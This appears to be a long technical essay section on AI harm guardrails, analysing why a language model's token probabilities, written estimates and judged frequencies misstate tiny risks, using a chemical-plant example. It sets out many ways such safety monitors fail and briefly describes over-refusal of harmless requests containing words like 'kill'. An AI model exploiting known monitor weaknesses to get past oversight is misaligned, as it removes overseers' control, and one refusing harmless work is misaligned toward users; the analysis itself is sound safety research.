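One answer is to make the set so broad that it must contain the truth. Cohen and Hutter argue that a set of essentially all computable world models would make the assumption innocuous but the calculations intractable. In their 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues defend the assumption in a similar way, on the grounds that language, mathematics and code of unlimited length can express every known scientific model. Their guardrail uses the network's own estimate of harm, without the cautious maximum. But a broader set spreads the prior over more theories. A true theory that takes a million bits to write down would have a prior weight of about 2^-1,000,000, and α would have to be smaller still. Cohen and colleagues are also more doubtful about the assumption, which they call infeasible in many realistic contexts because a computational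 model of a person will never match the person exactly.

The set may not need to contain the exact truth. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), a paper on learning to control physical systems, notes that a system stays safe if the worst case in its set of models is at least as bad as reality. For a guardrail, this means a wrong theory can stand in for the true one if it never understates the harm and stays above the cut-off. The supermartingale argument still works if the stand-in always gives the data at least some fixed fraction of their true probability. Small errors make this hard to sustain because they compound. After 4,000 observations, a theory that gives each one 1% less than its true probability gives the data as a whole only about 3.5 × 10^-18 of their true probability, and a theory that fits better could push it out of the set.

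Bengio and colleagues hope that future bounds will need only partial explanations, like those people use when they think through what could go wrong before doing something dangerous. A guardrail could then flag that a setting might disable a safety valve, even without a correct theory of the rest of the plant.

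## Is the probability a model outputs the same as the probability of harm?

The harm bounds assume exact probabilities, but a real guardrail has to get its probabilities from a neural network, in the short term probably a language model. A language model can provide three kinds of number: the probability it assigns to each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), the frequency with which it shows a particular behaviour, and an estimate it writes out, such as "0.1%". These numbers can differ from each other, and from the risk of an accident, by many orders of magnitude.

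### Five probabilities

Suppose that theory B is true at the chemical plant, so changing the setting can disable the safety valve. A language model advises the operators and also serves as the guardrail. Someone who asked for "the probability of harm" might get any of these numbers:

| Probability | Example at the plant | Value |
|---|---|---|
| An answer, given a prompt | The model says "yes" when an operator asks whether the change will cause an accident | 0.02 |
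| A behaviour, over a range of prompts | The model recommends disabling a safety device, across all the questions that operators ask | 0.000003 |
| Harm, according to the network (Q) | The model's estimate that this change causes an accident | 0.00001 |
| Harm, according to exact Bayesian reasoning (P_n) | The average over theories A and B, given the plant's records | 0.001 |
| Harm in the world (P*) | The chance that this change causes an accident | 0.1 |

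The values for the answer and the behaviour are invented. Q, P_n and P* come from the earlier example, with a network that gives theory B a weight of 0.01% instead of 1%. The answer and the behaviour are text the model writes, while Q, P_n and P* concern an accident.

Even the frequency of a piece of text depends on whether the prompt or the sampled answer varies. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study models that always output the highest-scoring token. The same prompt always gives the same output, so "one in a million" means that one prompt in a million, drawn from a specified distribution, triggers the behaviour. Angell and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and sample many answers, so "one in a million" means one answer in a million to the same question. A token with a probability of 0.49 appears in about half of the sampled answers,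 but never appears under Wu and Hilton's rule if another token has 0.51. A behaviour that is very rare across ordinary prompts can also be certain on a prompt chosen by an attacker.

A model may almost never write dangerous advice and still misjudge how dangerous an action is, because training it to refuse certain requests doesn't teach it, for example, how valves fail. A model that forecasts accidents well could also help someone cause them. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a model can predict an action's consequences accurately without behaving as people want. It also describes refusals as resulting from an implicit estimate of the probability of harm, which can be too high when a harmless request contains a word like "kill". But we can't infer that estimate from the refusal rate alone, because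 the rate also depends on the level of risk at which the model starts to refuse.

### What goes into a token probability

Language models first learn to predict the next token in a large body of text. The result is a *base model*, which developers then *post-train* to follow instructions and to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) argues that neither stage makes the probability that a model writes a statement equal to the probability that the statement is true.

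A model might warn of an accident with "yes", "it could" or "there is some risk", so the probability of a warning is split among different phrases. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) addresses this by sampling many answers, using another language model to reduce each to a short standard form, and counting how often each meaning appears. This works for a question like "What is the capital of France?", but it is less clear how to count an answer like "possibly", which itself expresses a probability.

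Base models also imitate what people write, which differs from what happens. People rarely mention that a banana is yellow, so language models have tended to describe bananas as green. People also write little about an uneventful change to a control setting, but hundreds of pages about an explosion. A model that predicts text accurately could therefore greatly overestimate the risk of such a change, and underestimate a danger that nobody has written about. Models also imitate people imperfectly. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) found that when three in four people completed a sentence with the same word, language models gave that word a probability of only about 0.25.

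Post-training can distort a model's token probabilities further. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a model is rewarded for each correct prediction. Predicting heads 60% of the time would be right 52% of the time, but always predicting heads is right 60% of the time, so training pushes the probability of "heads" towards 1. Similarly, if an action causes harm once in a thousand times, the best prediction is always "no harm", just as it would be if the risk were one in a billion. A guardrail needs to distinguish between those two risks, but this kind of training pushes the probability of "harm" towards 0 in both cases.

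Base models are better calibrated, at least on questions with known answers. Nakkiran and colleagues found them well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The study measured a model's confidence in an answer as the share of its sampled answers that had the same meaning. The proposed explanation is that a base model with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy could reduce its training loss by lowering its confidence, so training tends to close the gap. Post-training with reinforcement learning broke this calibration, and so did reasoning step by step before answering. Token probabilities therefore still have some value despite Wagner and Abend's objection, but the objection is serious for the post-trained models that most people use.

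### Asking the model for a number

Recent models can describe the right probabilities but fail to act at those rates. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, choosing each with equal probability. If a model does this, an attacker can succeed at most 75% of the time. Over 1,024 separate requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C 70% of the time and server D about 0.1% of the time, so an attacker who always attacked D would succeed 99.9% of the time.

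Post-training seems to be part of the cause. When Gu and colleagues prompted models for a random digit, the post-trained Qwen3-8B put 66% of its token probability on a single digit, while the base version gave each digit between 5% and 14%. If a guardrail repeatedly sampled such a model's answer to whether an action would cause harm, the share of "yes" answers might be far from the probability the same model outputs when prompted for one.

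Wagner and Abend conclude that developers should ask the model for the probability itself. A model trained for accuracy then does best by reporting its estimate, because the estimate is now the answer. Current models' estimates may still be poor. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with four options. It measured confidence by the probability of the answer's letter, by the probability of "true" when the model was asked whether an option was correct, and by a percentage that the model wrote out. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, as a mean over the six models, where zero is perfect.

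| Source of the probability | Base models | Post-trained models in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Answer letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| "True" | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Written percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The written percentages were by far the worst. A model could get an error of 0.61 by writing 86% for every option. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the four letters share a total probability of at most 1, whereas the models rated each option separately in the other tests. Some earlier research instead found written probabilities better than token probabilities in post-trained models. A written probability of harm is the right kind of number for a guardrail, but it may be inaccurate or too coarse. A model that answers in whole percentages can't express a risk between 0 and 1%, and a threshold of 10^-8 is a million times smaller than 1%.

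Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models were more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. When models wrote their confidence as a percentage, the difference averaged 18 percentage points. If the same bias affects judgements of harm, a model that checks its own proposals will underestimate their risks, and a developer should present each proposal to the guardrail as someone else's.

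### Separating claims from facts

Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI's estimates to avoid these problems from the start. The network's training data contain two kinds of record. Factual records contain direct measurements, program outputs or proven statements. Almost everything else is recorded as a claim someone made, with details such as the source and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's website is recorded as evidence of what the society wrote in 2025.

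Training also makes the network estimate whether each claim is true. If the data include a manufacturer's claim that a setting is safe, the possible explanations that the network evaluates must include "the setting is safe". The guardrail can then use the network's estimate of whether the setting is safe, instead of its prediction of what someone would write about it.

Suppose 1% of settings are dangerous, but the manufacturer calls every setting safe in its bulletins. A network that predicts the text of bulletins should give the word "dangerous" a probability near zero, while a network that estimates whether a setting is dangerous should keep its estimate at 1%, because the bulletins give it no new information. If the manufacturer instead admits half of the dangers, a bulletin calling a setting safe should lower the estimate to about 0.5%.

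Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour factual explanations because one fact can account for many claims. For example, a sticking valve would explain an operator's complaint, a repair invoice and a warning in a manual, while a theory about what people say would have to explain each separately. They have specified what the training should achieve, but do not yet have a finished method or experimental results. They present the main assumptions as hypotheses to test, for example by checking that the network distinguishes "X is true" from "someone claimed X" and answers consistently when the wording or language changes.

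Research on ordinary language models gives some indirect support. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes models fine-tuned on two news sources that disagreed about fictional chatbots, and on examples that matched one source more often than the other. The models learned to give the more reliable source's answers. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that a simple classifier could use the internal values of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to tell whether the preceding statements were true or false. Ordinary training can therefore give a model some information about truth and reliability.

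Models often misuse information about how reliable a source is. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions, along with a source's prediction and how often that source was right. When there are four options, a source that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, so its prediction should have no influence. If the source is never right, its answer should be ruled out. Both models shifted towards the source's answer in both cases. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) found large differences between models when a misleading source's stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%. Gemma followed the wrong answer 1.3% of the time at the lower figure and 58.6% at the higher one, while GPT-5.4's rate stayed fairly stable.

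Older models also often failed to keep unreliable claims out of their writing. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 summarised a reliable source and a Reddit source, with instructions to ignore unreliable material. The Reddit source influenced 57% to 87% of their summaries, depending on the model and the reliable source. None of these models had training data like the Scientist AI's, so their failures illustrate the problem but don't test the proposed solution.

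The solution also depends on sorting the records correctly. If a faulty sensor's reading enters the data as "the temperature was 40 degrees", exact Bayesian reasoning will treat that temperature as certain, whereas "the sensor read 40 degrees" would allow for a fault. Bengio and colleagues accept that sorting errors will sometimes happen and propose checks on data quality and more cautious answers where the stakes are high.

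### Three errors in one estimate

Even when a guardrail asks about harm in the right way, its estimate can be wrong for three reasons. It may differ from Q, Q may differ from P_n, and P_n may differ from P*. The ratios multiply:

estimate / P* = (estimate / Q) × (Q / P_n) × (P_n / P*).

If the network outputs Q directly, the estimate is Q. But the Scientist AI can also sample explanations and average the probability of harm over them, which only approximates the average over all the explanations the network could produce. If the plant's guardrail samples 100 theories from a network that gives theory B a weight of 0.01%, there is a 99% chance that none of them is B, in which case the estimate is zero. If one of them is B, the estimate is 0.1 / 100 = 0.001, which is a hundred times Q.

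In that second case the errors partly cancel:

0.001 / 0.1 = 100 × (1/100) × (1/100) = 1/100.

The estimate is a hundred times too low. Drawing many more samples would bring it down to Q, which is 10,000 times too low. Removing one error can therefore make the final estimate less accurate, and extra samples don't reduce the other two errors.

This formula doesn't include how often a model writes harmful text. To use this frequency as evidence about H, a developer must first make sure that it measures harmful text correctly, and then connect the text to the harm.

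### When the judge of harm is wrong

Researchers who sample thousands of answers usually rely on an automated judge to decide which are harmful. Angell and colleagues used a model that scores each answer from 0 to 1, and counted a score of at least 0.75 as harmful. Their method therefore estimates the probability that an answer gets a high score from the judge, which may differ from the probability that the answer is harmful.

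If the judge makes mistakes, the measured rate is

(true rate × detection rate) + ((1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate).

Suppose one answer in a million is harmful, and the judge flags every harmful answer but also flags one in 10,000 harmless ones. The measured rate is then about 0.000101, or 101 times the true rate, and 99% of the flagged answers are harmless. If the judge missed half of the harmful answers, the measured rate would fall by only 0.5%, so the developer would probably not notice. A more efficient sampling method would produce the same wrong rate with less computation.

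Subtracting the false alarms helps only if developers know the false-alarm rate accurately. If they believe it is 0.00009 instead of 0.0001, the corrected estimate is 0.000011, still 11 times too high. If they believe it is 0.00011, the corrected estimate is negative. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 1% would take about 100 million answers known to be harmless, and the remaining uncertainty would still be as large as the true rate of harmful answers.

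It is easier to have people check the flagged answers. Out of ten million answers, the judge would flag about 1,010, of which 10 would be harmful. The reviewers have to be accurate too, because wrongly confirming 1% of the false alarms would double the count of harmful answers. They would also never see the harmful answers that the judge missed.

The guardrail can learn the judge's errors if developers train it on the judge's labels. H then means "the judge flagged this". If the judge's false alarms are unpredictable, even a perfectly trained network will give every action a risk of at least about 0.0001, so a guardrail with a threshold of 10^-8 will block everything.

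### What happens after the output

Even a perfect judge of a model's text would not measure the probability of harm, which also depends on what people do with the text. Suppose a model gives usable instructions for an attack in one answer in 10,000, one recipient in 100 tries to follow them, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. The risk is then one successful attack per billion answers. If the users are instead a group that has already decided to attack and has the equipment, perhaps all of them will try and half will succeed. The risk is then one successful attack per 20,000 answers, which is 50,000 times as high, even though the model's answers are the same.

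Harm can also follow from text that looks harmless. The command that changes the plant's setting has a 10% chance of causing an accident, but it is routine, so a judge that read only the command would have no reason to flag it. If an independent safety system stopped 99% of such accidents, the same command would have a 0.1% chance of causing one. In conversations, the chance of harm may depend on the reader. Hu, Zhang and colleagues note that an answer that is safe for most people can harm someone vulnerable. A guardrail therefore needs information about the plant's safety systems or the reader, as well as the output, to estimate the probability of H.

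## Why do trained networks get the smallest probabilities wrong?

Even if developers define H precisely and train a network to output its probability directly, the output, Q, can be wrong by a large factor when the probability is small. Some features of ordinary training push small probabilities down, so that a guardrail allows dangerous actions, while others push them up, so that it blocks harmless ones. Multiplying every estimate by a fixed safety factor won't correct these errors, because they go in both directions.

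### Too few events

If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, a developer needs about a million records of comparable actions to expect one accident. Even then, there is a 37% chance that the records contain none. With 100,000 records, there is a 90% chance of no accidents, which would make the observed rate zero. If those records do contain one accident, the observed rate is ten times too high. Having too few records therefore usually produces an underestimate and occasionally a large overestimate. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare failures of AI systems, estimates that measuring a probability of 10^-5 to within 10% takes about ten million runs. By the same rule, measuring 10^-8 would take ten billion.

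When the records contain no accidents, the estimate depends on the prior. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, give the standard formula for the probability of a yes-or-no event that has happened s times in N trials:

(s + k) / (N + 2k),

where k is the strength of a prior that treats both outcomes alike. After a million trials without an accident, the formula gives 10^-6 if k is 1 and 10^-9 if k is 0.001. With k at 1, a guardrail with a threshold of 10^-8 would block an action until it had about 100 million safe trials behind it. With k at 0.001, the same guardrail would allow the action after 100,000. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the choice of k matters more than the records do.

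### A weak penalty for underestimates

Developers usually train networks to minimise *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to whatever happened. If the true probability is p and the network outputs q, its average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

measured in units called nats. The corresponding excess for squared error is (p − q)². With p at 10^-6, the two formulas give:

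| Prediction | Excess log loss (nats) | Excess squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 9.9 × 10^-4 | 1.0 × 10^-6 |
| 10^-5 | 6.7 × 10^-6 | 8.1 × 10^-11 |
| 10^-6 (correct) | 0 | 0 |
| 10^-7 | 1.4 × 10^-6 | 8.1 × 10^-13 |
| 10^-9 | 5.9 × 10^-6 | 1.0 × 10^-12 |
| 0 | infinite | 1.0 × 10^-12 |

If the true probability of an accident is one in a million, a thousandfold overestimate adds about 170 times as much to the expected log loss as a thousandfold underestimate, and a million times as much to the expected squared error. The overestimate slightly increases the loss on every safe example, while the underestimate increases it only on the rare examples that end in an accident. Log loss is infinite if the network predicts zero and an accident occurs, but if the data contain no accidents, predicting zero gets the best possible score.

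Both losses are still lowest at the correct prediction, so a network with unlimited data and perfect training would reach it. But doing so would lower its loss very little. Nakkiran and colleagues expect training to close a gap between 70% confidence and 60% accuracy, which would lower the loss by about 0.023 nats per example. Correcting the thousandfold underestimate lowers it by about 3,800 times less, so their argument gives little reason to expect calibration at one in a million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) similarly warns that averaging the loss over all inputs leaves models prone to highly undesirable outputs on a few rare inputs.

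In experiments reported in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022), older language models erred in the expected direction. They underestimated the probability of sequences from the language they were trained on, and the rarer the sequence, the larger the underestimate. They also overestimated the probability of ill-formed sequences, which may be where some of the missing probability went. *Making Heads and Tails of Models with Marginal Calibration for Sparse Tagsets* (Kranzlein, Liu and Schneider, 2021) reports that networks that label words with hundreds of grammatical or semantic tags are often overconfident about common tags and underconfident about rare ones. These experiments don't separate the effect of the weak penalty from the effect of having few examples.

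Training with squared error can also hide rare extremes when a network predicts a quantity instead of a probability, because the best prediction is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If there is a 1% chance that tomorrow will reach 45 °C and a 99% chance that it will reach 30 °C, the best forecast under squared error is 30.15 °C, which doesn't show that 45 °C is possible.

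### Wrong labels and smoothed labels

Random labelling errors push small probabilities up, as an automated judge's false alarms do. If labellers flip 1% of the labels, a network that fits them perfectly outputs about 0.01 whether the true risk is 10^-6 or 10^-9. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes how to recover the clean probability by inverting the effect of known flip rates. But the outputs for a one-in-a-million risk and for no risk differ by only about 0.000001, so the network would have to be accurate to that level for the correction to work. Missed harms matter less if they are random. If labellers miss a random half of all accidents, the learned probability only halves. But if they always miss one kind of accident, the network learns that it never happens.

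*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) shows the upward push from wrong labels in a small text classifier trained on 2,818 examples. With clean labels, the classifier's average confidence was 6.6 percentage points above its accuracy. It was 4.6 points below accuracy with 10% of the labels wrong, and 24.3 points below with 40% wrong. A classifier that is underconfident in its preferred answer gives too much probability to the others. Accuracy barely changed at 10% noise, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the shift. Each noisy setting was run only once, and the final adjustment of confidence also used wrong labels, which may account for part of the effect.

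Safety data contain many labelling errors. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a model that flags harmful prompts, reviewed 1,420 apparent failures on safety benchmarks and attributed 51.5% of them to wrong labels. It suggests annotators tend to mark borderline cases as harmful. In *Protect* (2025), a second model disagreed with about 21% of the original labels in a guardrail's training data, mostly because the labels had marked acceptable items as failures. If most such errors are in borderline cases, they may not raise the estimate for a plainly routine action the way random label flips would.

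Developers sometimes soften training labels, a technique called *label smoothing*. This can improve calibration on common questions but make small probabilities impossible to express. With a common setting of 0.1 and two classes, a "safe" label becomes 95% safe and 5% harmful, and a network that fits these labels never outputs a risk below 0.05. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that smoothing improved the calibration of a model with eight billion parameters, with much smaller gains at three billion and one billion.

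### Data that the network separates perfectly

A classifier usually computes a score z and converts it into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A score of −7 gives about 0.0009, and a score of −14 gives about 8 × 10^-7. Once every training example has a score on the correct side of zero, the network can always reduce its loss by multiplying all the scores by the same factor greater than 1. Doubling the scores roughly squares each small probability, although the ranking stays the same and the network has learned nothing new.

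This can happen even when safe and harmful cases overlap. Leonte, Huser and Veraart (2026), in *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes*, point out that a finite dataset may contain none of the rarer examples that are hard to classify. For instance, a change that causes an accident one time in a thousand will probably look safe in 200 records. Further training then pushes its estimated risk towards 0, and pushes the estimated risk of actions that resemble the recorded accidents towards 1.

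*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a single-layer classifier with more parameters than training examples is trained until it converges, its log loss on new data grows without limit and its calibration error never disappears. The paper also proves that if training stops at the right time, the learned probabilities approach the true ones as data accumulate. In a simulation with 2,000 parameters and 1,000 examples, errors on new data were small with suitable early stopping and grew once the classifier fitted the training data perfectly.

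The stopping time in the proof depends on the true parameters, which developers don't know. They normally choose when to stop by checking the loss on held-out data, but those data are also unlikely to contain the rare accidents. Leonte and colleagues avoid training repeatedly on the same examples by simulating new ones during training. This requires a simulator that produces the rare cases at the right rate.

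### Rebalanced training data

Because accidents are rare, developers often duplicate the harmful examples or discard most of the safe ones. Suppose one real example in a million is harmful and the training set is half harmful. The network's estimated odds of harm are then about a million times too high, so an action with a true risk of 10^-6 gets an estimate of 0.5, and one with a risk of 10^-9 gets 0.001.

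A developer can reverse the effect of rebalancing by dividing the odds by a million. Rebalancing could then help, because a threshold of 10^-8 corresponds to about 0.01 in the balanced data, and a network can learn to recognise 0.01 much more easily. But the correction requires the real base rate, which is unknown for a catastrophe with no recorded cases. If the developer assumes that harm occurs once in a million examples and it occurs once in 100 million, the corrected odds are all a hundred times too high.

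The upward shift is well documented in medicine. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, trained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with and without rebalancing. The models ranked patients about equally well either way, but rebalancing raised the average squared error of their probabilities by 0.029 to 0.080. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, also found that resampling worsened the calibration of tree-based models, and recommends recalibrating them afterwards. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular technique for generating artificial examples of a rare class, cites simulations in which recalibration didn't always correct the miscalibration. None of the 71 empirical studies in its collection measured calibration.

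Giving rare examples extra weight has a similar effect. According to *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series* (2026), this weighting makes a network overestimate extreme events for all inputs, so the network needs a correction afterwards. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) found that such corrections sometimes worsened calibration when there were very few tail events, even for predictors that needed no correction. Making smaller corrections when there were fewer events greatly reduced this harm.

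All these methods need data that includes some events. Even the rarest outcome in Andersen and colleagues' datasets, low blood sugar in intensive care, occurred in 1.85% of cases.

### Post-training on human preferences

Post-training can change a language model's probabilities by much larger factors. When developers train a model on people's preferences, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the result when there are two possible answers and training reaches its optimum:

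new odds = original odds × (preference odds)^(1/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty, typically between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80% of people prefer one answer, the preference odds are 4 to 1. With β at 0.1, training raises them to the tenth power, or about a million to one.

Suppose a model gives the answer "dangerous" a probability of 1% before training, and raters prefer "safe" by 4 to 1. After training, the probability of "dangerous" is about 10^-8. This looks like a precise estimate of a tiny risk, but the drop from 1% reflects only the raters' preferences. If raters instead prefer "dangerous" by 4 to 1, the same calculation gives it a probability of 99.99%, so the direction of the error depends on which answer raters reward.

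In practice, training may stop short of this optimum. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) found that alignment training sharply reduced the number of plausible ways a model might continue a text. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made models more overconfident when tested on mathematics. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that outputs after supervised fine-tuning could be too similar or too varied, depending on the model and dataset.

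Slocum and colleagues propose a training objective that controls diversity separately. At one setting, the model gives each answer in proportion to the share of people who prefer it. That would prevent the million-to-one distortion, but the model's probability of answering "dangerous" would then reflect how many people prefer that answer, which is still not the probability of an accident.

Training on text written by other models can also remove rare outcomes. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites earlier work that found this in models trained repeatedly on generated data. A simple explanation is that the generated text may contain no examples of a rare outcome. If one model writes 100,000 examples for another, an outcome with a probability of one in a million will probably not be among them.

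### Actions unlike the training data

A guardrail will also have to assess actions that no one has tried before. Suppose the chemical plant has a million records of harmless setting changes, and an agent proposes a new kind of change. With k at 1, the earlier formula gives a risk of about 10^-6 if all the records are comparable to the new change, 0.01 if only 98 are, and 0.5 if none are. A neural network's estimate depends implicitly on which changes it has learned to treat as similar. If the new change looks routine but affects a different part of the plant, the estimate will probably be too low.

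Ideally, a network's predictions would at least become less certain for inputs farther from its training data. Grefsrud and colleagues tested six methods on three artificial datasets with known probabilities. All six were reasonably well calibrated on data similar to the training data, but away from those data, none of the four neural-network methods consistently indicated a lack of evidence.

Tests on extreme weather have had mixed results. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a model trained without the strongest tropical cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms. The paper's own rainfall model was trained without the 96 most extreme storm windows in its data, yet it generated storms that resembled them. But its developers supplied the first hours of rain and asked for an extreme storm, so the test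 doesn't show whether the model would generate such storms as often as they occur. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that the best learned model predicted cyclone positions better than a leading physics-based system for about 90% of the storms they compared, but underestimated peak winds.

Learned models did better on record heat. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, divided the number of records in 2022 by the number each system had forecast. The result was about 0.97 for the best learned model, where 1 is perfect, and 1.48 for the physics-based system, which forecast too few. Extrapolation just beyond the data can therefore work well, at least when familiar physical processes still apply. But a record here was any temperature above the highest for that place, month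 and hour in 39 years. In a stable climate, that would happen roughly once in a thousand forecasts, which is 100,000 times as often as an event at a threshold of 10^-8.

### When small probabilities can be built from larger ones

The aircraft engineers' method of multiplying the probabilities of separate failures avoids much of this difficulty. Suppose an accident at the chemical plant requires a valve to fail (one chance in 1,000), an alarm to fail (one in 1,000) and an operator to miss the problem (one in 100). If the three are independent, the probability of the accident is 10^-8. Measuring all three probabilities to within 10% takes about 210,000 trials in total, while measuring the accident's probability directly to the same precision would take about ten billion. A theory that describes the valve, the alarm and the operator can therefore give a good estimate of the probability of an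 accident that has never happened.

Networks can use the same principle. Leonte and colleagues needed to learn the ratio between two very different probability distributions, but the amount of data this requires grows exponentially with the difference between them. They split the ratio into a product of easier ratios and trained a classifier for each. If the total difference is 15 nats, dividing it into five equal steps reduces the number of examples needed from about e^15, or 3.3 million, to 5e^3, or about 100, ignoring constant factors. They also prove that the errors of the separate steps, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, add up instead of multiplying.

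Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is conditional on the earlier failures. Engineers need to know how often the alarm fails when the valve has already failed, but 100,000 valve tests will produce only about 100 valve failures in which to check the alarm. If the alarm fails one time in ten under those conditions, instead of the assumed one in a thousand, the real risk is a hundred times the calculated one. Errors in the same direction also multiply, so if all three estimates are half the true value, the product is eight times too low.

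A shared cause can produce a larger error. Suppose a power cut disables the valve, the alarm and the operator's screen together on one occasion in 100,000. The risk of an accident is then at least 10^-5, a thousand times the calculated figure. In 100,000 separate tests of either the valve or the alarm, the power cut would cause about one of every hundred failures, so the problem would not be apparent from either set of results. An agent with access to all three systems could cause the same accident with a single command.

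## How well calibrated are current models at small probabilities, and can it be checked?

Developers can measure and correct these errors for probabilities above about 1%, where current models' calibration varies from fair to poor. Near a threshold of 10^-8, they would have almost no harm events to measure, because these would average one per 100 million actions.

### What a test without failures shows

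Suppose a developer runs n independent trials, each with the same probability p of harm, and no harm occurs. The probability of that result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), so np is about −ln 0.05, or 3, and the bound is about 3/n. With 300 clean trials, the developer can conclude that the rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 10^-6 takes three million clean trials, and showing that it is below 10^-8 takes 300 million. If one harm event occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

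A safe system can easily fail this test. If its true rate is half the limit of 10^-6, it still has a 78% chance of causing at least one harm event in three million trials. To have a 95% chance of passing, its true rate must be about 58 times lower than the limit.

The trials also have to be independent and relevant. If trials come in groups of a thousand that all succeed or all fail, such as similar changes at one plant, each group counts as only one trial. Three million trials then count as 3,000, and the bound is one in a thousand. Three million routine changes also provide little evidence about a kind of change that isn't among them.

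### Forecasting questions

The most direct test of a language model's probabilities is to ask about events that haven't happened yet, such as whether a company will file to go public by a certain date. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), all the models tested on 300 prediction-market questions were overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12 percentage points for the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 39.5 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning.

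Results for unlikely events look better. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes models as "decently well-calibrated" on events with less than a 10% chance, although one model assigned near-certainty to events that happened only half the time. But the range from 0 to 10% includes every probability that matters for a guardrail against catastrophes. If a model gave 30 events a probability of 1% each and those forecasts were exactly right, there would be a 74% chance that none of the events happened. It would also be almost certain that none happened if the true probabilities were 10^-8.

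Systems built for forecasting have since caught up with people. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters scored only 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, a statistical tie. Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs these contests, used 297 questions in its spring 2026 tournament, and the professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus's standard prompt for its own bots ends with a template for a two-digit percentage, so the smallest nonzero probability that fits is 1%.

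*AI Forecasting in 2026*, a summary of 11 Metaculus analyses, reports that 38% of the prize-winning bots in autumn 2025 also limited how extreme their forecasts could be, and that these bots tended to score higher than the other winners. The likely reason is that in a tournament, one very confident mistake can wipe out a season's gains, while a correct extreme forecast adds little to the score. But a forecaster that never goes below 1%, for example, is useless for enforcing a threshold of 10^-8.

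Forecasters can also be consistently wrong about a whole subject. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 top forecasters, human and AI, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the seven Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one. One miss proves little, since one in twenty events with a 5% probability should happen, but Alexander describes it as part of a pattern in which forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

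Models can overestimate their own chance of success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model chose open conjectures in geometry and estimated its chance of resolving each one. Its average estimate for 87 conjectures was 62%, but it resolved nine, or 10%. The estimates still ranked the conjectures fairly well. When a conjecture it resolved was compared with one it didn't, the resolved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time.

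More capable models don't necessarily forecast extremes better. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested 28 models on predicting quantities in a strategy game, such as the size of a treasury, by giving five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. More capable models were more accurate at the shortest horizon (a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy) but less accurate at the longest (−0.42), although they still did better on yes-or-no questions. The more capable models had projected growth further, so their 90th percentiles were much too high when growth stopped.

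Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,339 measles seasons in US states and territories, and in episodes of hyperinflation. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6's response mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise Brazilian prices, but its median forecast was still about seven million times too high. If high values were dangerous, overestimates like this would make a guardrail too cautious.

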